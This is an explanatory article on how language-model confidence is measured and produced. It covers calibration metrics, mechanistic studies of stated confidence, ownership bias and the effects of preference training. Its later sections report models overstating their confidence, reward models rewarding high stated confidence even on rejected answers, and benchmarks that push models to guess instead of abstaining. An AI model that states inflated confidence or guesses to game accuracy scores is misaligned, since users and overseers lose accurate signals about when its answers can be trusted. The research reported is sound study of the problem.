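# Measuring how confident a language model should be taken to be: stated confidence, retrieval scores, uncertainty flags and agreement between calls

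## What a confidence score should tell you and how it is tested

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it usually produces something that looks like an answer, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. A confidence score is a number that estimates how far to trust an answer. Readers can use it to decide which answers to check, and software can use it to hold back doubtful ones.

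A confidence score can come from the model's own statement of how sure it is, from the scores a search step gave the documents behind the answer, from hedges and warning tags in the text, or from how well several answers to the same or a reworded question agree. The same tests work for all of these, because they need only the score for each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was right. Developers seldom publish the results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none gave a figure for how well confidence matches accuracy.

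### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

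where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Long answers end up with tiny probabilities, so researchers often take the $n$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. This looks like a ready-made confidence score, but it measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and they split the probability between them. People and programs that receive only the finished text never see these numbers anyway.

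The temperature, written $T$, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of drawing the more likely token approaches 1. In a typical research setup, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.6, choosing each token from at most the 20 most likely. Not every provider lets users set the temperature. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that the service they used for Claude Sonnet 5 rejects a temperature setting, so they had to use the provider's default.

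A *call* is one request to a model together with the answer it returns. Two calls with the same request can return different answers because of the random draws.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents before calling the model. The system splits the documents into passages, gives each a retrieval score for how closely it matches the question, and adds the highest-scoring few to the prompt. The model can then draw on those passages as well as what it learned in training. RAG supplies missing facts, but it also introduces a new kind of error, in which the answer contradicts the retrieved passages. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, add that a RAG system may make few errors because its search is good, even though the model is no better at telling when it needs to search.

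### Truth and stability

A confidence score can estimate the chance that an answer is true or measure how consistently the model gives it, and much confusion comes from computing one and interpreting it as the other. Suppose a user asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened, and it answers 1932 nine times and 1935 once. A score of 0.9 for "1932" fairly describes the model's consistency, since the model will probably give the same answer if asked again. But the score doesn't establish a 90% chance that the bridge opened in 1932.

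Yona and colleagues build their proposal on stability. They define a model's *intrinsic confidence* in an assertion $A$ by sampling $k$ further answers and counting the number $m$ that contradict it:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=\frac{k-m}{k}$$

One conflicting date in ten, as with the bridge, gives 0.9. Next they measure *decisiveness*, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, the probability that a reader would give the assertion on the strength of its wording alone. In practice a second language model does the reading. A response is *faithful* to the extent that the two agree, averaged over its assertions:

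$$\mathrm{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\left|\mathrm{dec}(A)-\mathrm{conf}(A)\right|$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of assertions in the response. If the model gives 1932 with an intrinsic confidence of 0.9 and words it so timidly that a reader takes it for a coin toss, the faithfulness is 0.6.

The advantage of *faithful uncertainty* is that we can check it without knowing when the bridge opened, by comparing the model's wording with its sampled answers. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to check. The drawback is that a model gets full marks if it flatly states the same false date in every call. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to better training.

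Current models are some way off even this target. The standard summary score averages faithfulness evenly over confidence levels, so a model cannot score well just by being confident about everything. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to intrinsic confidence, and Yona and colleagues put current models at 0.5 to 0.7. Prompts that ask for expressions of doubt raise the score by up to 0.2, according to *MetaFaith* (2025), though the best prompt differs from model to model. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers seven models and five datasets, found no gain in faithfulness from reasoning training alone. Yona and colleagues, however, saw encouraging signs that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, express their confidence better.

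Most users want to know about truth, and the usual measures compare confidence with truth.

### The measures, with ten answers

Suppose a test has $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

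$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their absolute values. Its measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12 P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

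Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose six of ten answers are right. A constant scorer gives every answer 0.6. A sorting scorer gives 0.95 to each right answer and 0.75 to each wrong one.

| Scorer | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
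| Constant (always 0.6) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Sorting (0.95 if right, 0.75 if wrong) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.23 |

The constant scorer has one occupied bin, with accuracy and confidence both at 0.6, so its ECE is 0. It is still useless for finding the four wrong answers. The sorting scorer has a gap of 0.05 on six answers and 0.75 on four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33. That is very poor, yet a cut-off at 0.8 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones. Its scores are also easy to correct, because anyone who has seen its results on test questions can read 0.95 as 1 and 0.75 as 0. Relabelling cannot make the constant scorer separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them all the same score.

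*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model has an ECE of zero if it is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence. If it were always right at that confidence, its ECE would be the worst possible. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, all ten of the sorting scorer's answers fall into the same bin, and its ECE drops from 0.33 to 0.27 even though no score has changed.

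The Brier score rewards honest probabilities: on average, a forecaster does best by giving the probability it actually holds. For that reason ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used it to compare 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a random guesser that gives its true odds. But a Brier score is a blend. In the table 0.24 and 0.23 are nearly the same, for scorers with opposite faults. Splitting the score, as weather forecasters have done since the 1970s, recovers the difference:

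$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within bins, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the constant scorer and 0.2265 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.2265 for the sorting scorer. This decomposition is exact when all scores in a bin are equal and approximate otherwise.

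A system that may decline to answer needs one more picture. Set a threshold $\tau$, answer only when confidence reaches it, and let $N_\tau$ be the number of questions still answered. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the two quantities to plot, coverage $\phi$ and the error rate among the answers given, $R$:

$$\phi(\tau)=\frac{N_\tau}{N},\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{1}{N_\tau}\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge\tau}(1-y_i)$$

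Moving $\tau$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve of error rate against coverage. The sorting scorer can answer 60% of the questions with no errors. The constant scorer can either answer every question and get 40% wrong, or answer none.

Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it. One very confident error distorts that area, because it enters when few answers have been included and so raises $R$ over a stretch of the curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a variant that gives such errors less weight and can be calculated directly from accuracy and AUROC. The full curve is still more useful to a user with a particular tolerance for error.

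### What good calibration leaves undone

Real scorers fall between these two. Yona and colleagues argue that research has focused on calibration, which language models can often achieve, but that eliminating errors depends on discrimination, at which they are much weaker.

Their main illustration is a simulation with no language model in it. They generated 25,000 synthetic answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew scores from two overlapping distributions, Beta(1.8, 1.0), which leans high, for right answers and Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans low, for wrong ones. They then applied isotonic regression, a standard method that rescales scores to match observed accuracy while keeping their order. The rescaled scores were almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of about 0.014, and had an AUROC of 0.71. When they raised the threshold until errors fell from 25% to 5%, the system had to discard 52%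 of its right answers, a loss they call the "utility tax".

That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system no longer answers. The system still answers 36% of the questions correctly (48% of the original 75%) and 5% wrongly, so about 12% of the answers a user receives are wrong. Reducing that 12% to 5% means losing far more right answers. According to the two published distributions, a threshold of 0.985 on the raw score keeps 2.7% of the right answers and 0.4% of the wrong ones. Roughly one in twenty of the remaining answers is then wrong, but the system answers very few questions.

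The choice of 0.71 rests on a literature review in which Yona and colleagues found AUROCs of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions, including an average of 0.79 over 30 pairings of model and task in one well-known study of agreement between samples. The tax is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only from about 0.95, which they describe as far above any reported method for knowledge-heavy tasks. Other papers report AUROCs near 0.95 on easier questions. Meyer and colleagues measured 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence that two current models stated alongside their answers to TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, though with only eight or nine errors per model. Xi and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and for one model it reached 0.948 on TriviaQA but only 0.70 on SimpleQA, a set chosen to be hard. Yona and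 colleagues' range looks about right for obscure facts, which are their main concern.

The remaining claim, which is labelled as conjecture, is that models may fundamentally lack the information to separate their true answers from their false ones. The evidence is circumstantial. For example, probes for truthfulness work poorly on new material, and training models to confess to misbehaviour did not teach them to confess to factual errors. Others think the information is there and that better probes will find it. The simulation cannot settle this because it assumes that right and wrong answers overlap, then calculates how much is lost as a result.

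Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found that good calibration did not necessarily come with good discrimination between right and wrong answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) report an example in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. On 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models got 28% right, stated confidence (after rescaling) had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence scored well because it stayed near the overall accuracy, much as a constant scorer would. Agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE would have meant picking the worse signal.

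A high AUROC can also make a confidence score look more useful than it is. The probe of Xi and colleagues did well mostly by separating questions the model could answer from questions it could not. Its AUROC was only about 0.65 among different answers to the *same* question. That is a serious weakness when picking the best of several candidate answers, though it hardly matters when deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

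### What can spoil a test

Every measure above assumes that the labels $y_i$ are correct, but answer keys contain mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) points out that benchmark labels are frozen at release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Of the items that Land's statistical detector flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. In a confidence test, Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong. In one case, the model correctly answered that Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, but the key listed ten. After they made corrections and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other, and both looked much better calibrated. A confident, correct answer looks like overconfidence when the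 key is wrong. However, they checked only the answers marked wrong, so their corrections could raise accuracy but not lower it.

Random mistakes in the key pull AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip with probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p)+p$$

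If right and wrong answers are equally common, flipping 5% of the labels lowers a true AUROC of 0.90 to 0.86. If 90% of the answers are right, the same share of flipped labels lowers it to about 0.77, because nearly a third of the answers labeled wrong are then correct. A clean answer key therefore matters most for accurate models.

Grading errors that correlate with the confidence score are worse than random ones because they can favour one method over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed this for answer length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Some automatic graders count the words an answer shares with the reference and so mark long answers down. Sequence probability also falls with length, so it agrees with these graders for a reason unrelated to correctness. Under such graders, answer length alone competed with serious confidence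 methods, but it came last when another language model did the grading. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using language models as graders after checking them against human judgments, and warn against using the same model to grade answers and produce the confidence scores.

Small samples tend to inflate ECE. Each bin's gap counts as positive whichever way it points, so chance fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated scorer that gives 0.6 to everything will have an average ECE of 0.12 on samples of ten questions. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten samples of 500 from the same pool. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives an estimator of squared calibration error that needs far fewer samples when there are many bins. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024)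 used confidence intervals and found no significant miscalibration in three language models whose ordinary ECEs were 7%, 9% and 14%. Stated confidence adds another problem because it bunches on a few round numbers, so ECE can depend on the number of bins. For GPT-5.2 on a standard multiple-choice exam, the ECE in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins.

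A model may ignore the requested format and give no readable confidence score. Most studies drop these answers without saying so. If a study fills in a score instead, the ECE can rise or fall depending on the value it chooses. Xi and colleagues could read a stated score in only 72% of Qwen3-14B's answers to one set of search-engine questions. The model's ECE was 0.436 on the readable answers, and setting the missing scores to 0 lowered it to 0.410, because a wrong answer with confidence 0 counts as perfectly calibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) counted unreadable responses as wrong but filled in the model's average confidence, or full confidence, which raised the ECE by 0.03 to 0.06.

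Xi and colleagues prefer to compare methods only on questions where all the methods produce enough scores. Ghosh and colleagues did the same, which left them with 842 questions. Before that, each signal had its own set of between 1,166 and 2,451 questions, and the ECEs of stated confidence and agreement were statistically indistinguishable. But the common set leaves out questions on which a model failed to give a usable score, and a warning may well have been most useful on those questions.

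## How a model produces the confidence it states

A model's *stated confidence* is the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Research papers usually call this verbalized confidence. The model writes it like any other text, and nothing in the software ties the digits "90" to the probabilities the model gave the words of its answer. The number could reflect a judgment of that answer, or it could be little more than a habit of writing high numbers. Researchers have tried to find out which by intervening inside models whose internals are public.

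### From the answer to the number

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations. A mechanism called attention lets a token's activations depend on those of earlier tokens, but not on anything later in the text.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this fact to find out when a model assesses its answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. It answered 77% of nearly 8,000 TriviaQA questions correctly. Each prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break and instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which the model wrote its choice. If the model works out its confidence only when asked,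 it should do so at the final colon. If it assesses its answers automatically, an assessment should already exist at the line break, before the instructions.

They first tried to change the assessment directly. They averaged the activations at the line break over the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and over the 25 with the lowest, and used the difference between the two averages as a "confidence direction". Adding a small multiple of this direction at the line break raised the confidence the model then stated, and subtracting one lowered it. This *steering* worked best in layers 21 to 25 of 62. It also worked at the final colon, but in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the last token before the answer, where the model settles on the answer's first word.

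In the next test, disabling the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions lowered stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the token after it recovered none.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stores only the answer, with confidence computed later at the final colon. They copied activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence stated for a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than when the two questions had the same confidence, even though the second question and its answer stayed in place.

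Finally, they cut attention links, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the links from the final colon to the question or the answer changed about 10% of the digits, no more than cutting a link to an irrelevant token. Cutting the link from the final colon to the line break changed 21%. Cutting the link from the line break back to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to form its assessment at the line break, using the tokens of the answer, and to store it there until it is retrieved at the final colon.

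This is probably the main route, but not the only one. With the longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, presumably because the assessment could pass through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Hiding the answer from every later token changed 70% of the chosen classes, and restoring access for the line break alone still left 40% changed.

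Transplants and restorations gave similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But in Magistral, overwriting the line break's activations with an average made no difference, apparently because its written reasoning already held the same information. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test rewording their prompts or telling the models to sound confident or unsure.

### What the assessment contains

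Most simply, a model's stated confidence could be based on the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarized those probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token. Together these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%. Stated confidence must therefore depend on more than token probabilities, and they suggest that it reflects how well the answer fits the question. A model that assesses this separately could in principle detect a mistake after making it.

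But these percentages describe variation in the stated number, and that number can contain more information without being more accurate. In the same experiment, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The 38% also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering at the line break worked best. Simple classifiers could predict confidence from the activations even at tokens where steering had no effect, so finding information in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it.

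### A push towards high numbers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then, in a second step, gave its confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they made a copy of the conversation with the true answer swapped in and everything else unchanged. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", and the copy replaced this with "politician".

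They compared the two versions by the model's internal leaning towards high numbers:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal H} z_c(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal L} z_c(x)$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the raw score, or logit, that the model gives the first token of the number $c$ after the prompt $x$. The set $\mathcal H$ contains six high numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal L$ contains six low ones from 0 to 30. When the swap changed $L$, the stated number usually moved with it (the correlation was 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

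In some cases, the true answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, leaving it more confident in its own mistake than in the truth. Zhao and colleagues analyzed those cases and traced which internal connections accounted for the difference. From 528,000 connections in Qwen and 693,000 in Llama, they selected the top 3,000, which were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Removing these eliminated 74% to 79% of $L$ on the two sets of open-ended questions. The components they identified were largely the same on every question set.

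They then tried to correct the stated confidence. They took the activations of the ten most important components and subtracted a fraction of the average difference between the original and swapped versions, for every question, including those the model had answered correctly. The table gives the ECE before steering and at the best strength for each case.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
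|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA (facts about entities) | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen (search-engine questions) | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |

The results are good evidence that these components raise stated confidence, but weaker evidence that steering makes it more informative, because lowering every score will reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. For Llama on PopQA, slightly stronger steering cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the Brier score's uncertainty term was unchanged, and the score probably worsened because resolution fell. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from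 stated confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers. It had a lower ECE than steering in all four cases they compared.

### A real assessment with a biased readout?

Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a mechanism that is largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct. The second description is based on a further test with Qwen. They replaced the model's wrong answer with the true answer, another name for the true answer, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase (for Feilden, "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game"). On average, $L$ fell by 8.5 with the true answer, 8.2 with the other name for it, 7.7 with the plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with the unrelated phrase, so the true answer lowered $L$ about as much as the unrelated phrase did.

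The two accounts are compatible because they concern different token positions. Kumaran and colleagues found their assessment at the line break after the answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues intervened at the last token before the number. A model could store a rough but real assessment and then inflate it when producing the number. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows that its number carries some information about correctness, which a habit of writing high numbers could not supply by itself. Subtracting a fixed correction would remove inflation of roughly constant size.

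But a biased readout alone does not easily explain the substitution test. If the stored assessment tracked truth and the readout added a constant, "politician" should still have scored above "board game". The results fit better if the assessment measures how closely an answer matches the one the model would generate. That measure would fall for any substitute, true or false. It would also predict correctness fairly well wherever the model's knowledge is good, which may be why it looks like a judgment of truth in a larger model on trivia questions.

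These findings have limits. The tracing used only cases in which the truth had lowered confidence. In cases where the truth raised it, the same method picked out a completely different set of ten components, so these models respond to true answers through some other mechanism. None of the four substitutes restated the model's own answer in new words, such as "building designer" for "architect", so the test doesn't show whether confidence depends on the answer itself or on its wording. Neither team ran the other's experiment on its own models, which differ about ninefold in size.

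Rescaling can correct a readout that is uniformly too high, but not an assessment in which a familiar false claim ranks as more likely than an unfamiliar true one.

### Confidence in an answer because it is the model's own

A chat system marks each stretch of text as coming from the user or the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only who appeared to have given it. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placed each of the four options in turn in the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked the model how confident it was in that option. They tested six open models and, as a check on a commercial one, GPT-5.2. The table shows how much more confident the models were in an answer when it was presented as their own.

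| Way of asking | Six open models, average gap | GPT-5.2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*. Their headline figure of "up to 26%" higher confidence corresponds to the average increase for phrases, in percentage points. Individual models ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and exam questions without listed options, though some models showed almost none on the mathematics problems.

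Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, depending on how the model was asked, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Presenting answers as the user's therefore reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

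The result conflicts with *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which would make the model more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly treats whatever it appears to have written as correct, since it would otherwise have written something else. But the model would have chosen at most one of the four options, so most of the "own" answers in this test were not ones it would have given. Their place in the conversation was enough to raise its confidence. The wording may also have contributed, because the prompts for percentages used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

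In their substitution test, Zhao and colleagues put all the substitute answers in the assistant's part, and confidence still fell. Stated confidence thus seems to depend both on whether an answer is labelled as the model's and on whether the model would have given that answer.

A possible easy remedy for the bias is to paste the model's answer into a new request as if the user had proposed it. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how the model was asked. Much of that gain may come only from lower stated confidence, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear general separation between the confidence given to right and wrong answers, whether the answers appeared to come from the model or the user.

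### What training adds

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple reason. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let $\hat p(\mathcal A)$ be the total probability the model gives them, and $p(\mathcal A)$ their actual share of the training text. Now multiply the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor $s$ and rescale everything to add up to 1. If $\mathcal L(\hat p_s)$ is the resulting training loss, then

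$$\left|\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)\right|=\left|\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal L(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

If the two shares differ, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training is incomplete. A well-trained model should therefore have a small gap between them. This argument applies only to the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not to the numbers it writes about its own confidence.

Later training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six open models before and after this stage and found calibration worse afterwards. For the probabilities of the answer options on MMLU, the average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and most of the increase remained when they removed the chat format. For stated percentages, which were already poorly calibrated, it rose from 0.39 to 0.61.

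One likely cause of high stated confidence is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they prefer, and further training moves the language model towards answers that earn a high reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence affects a reward model's ratings. They attached a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models trained this way also gave mostly high confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions, while the versions from before this training used more of the scale.

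The effect of standard preference training on calibration is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their Llama model fell in nine of twelve comparisons, although they write that the training makes calibration worse. Accuracy often rose at the same time, which lowers the ECE of any model whose stated confidence is always near 100%. On one set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, so average confidence must have stayed close to 100%.

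Leng and colleagues also compared standard training, which contained no requests for a confidence score, with training that added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They kept the same reward model, which could now reward high scores directly. When Llama answered without written-out working, its scores after standard training still distinguished somewhat between right and wrong answers on three of the six question sets, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.65. Rewarding high scores directly lowered these AUROCs to between 0.50 and 0.52, little better than guessing.

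Teaching a model new facts can also make it worse at judging which questions it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they could answer a question correctly and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. Training on new facts raised accuracy in all seven but lowered the AUROC of this score in six. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while its AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Further training on the judgment itself repaired the models' self-judgment while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. The score predicts success before the model answers, so it is not quite the same as confidence in a finished answer.

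Tests may add to the problem. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA in a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

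Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points, answering beats abstaining only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>t$$

A model given the penalty for a wrong answer can guess when there is no penalty and answer more selectively when the penalty is high. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

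Some of the disagreement has been about what a hallucination is, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted. The later version of the OpenAI study avoids this dispute by applying its mathematics to errors of any kind. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues built on the study's argument, citing the pressure to answer as a reason to expect models to be overconfident in their responses.

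Test scores affect stated confidence only indirectly, however. The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but a model could guess and report 20% confidence without losing a point, because ordinary accuracy tests don't score stated confidence. For the same reason, they don't correct a reward model that favours high stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues also haven't trained otherwise identical models under the two kinds of scoring, which would show how much of the overconfidence comes from the tests.

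## How well stated confidence predicts errors, and attempts to repair it

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but they still tend to give higher numbers to their right answers than to their wrong ones. How useful the numbers are depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and the wording of the request. Training can remove much of the overconfidence, though it helps less on unfamiliar tasks.

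### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. They had registered their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models gave their chosen answers 88% confidence and got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions.

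Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess of $k$ years, a margin of $r$ years, a current age $a$ and a sex $s$, it is

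$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that the person survives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

When the margin widened from one year to 20, the models' average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true chance rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 points while the true chance rose by 82. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Any score that responds only partly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so a model's measured overconfidence depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

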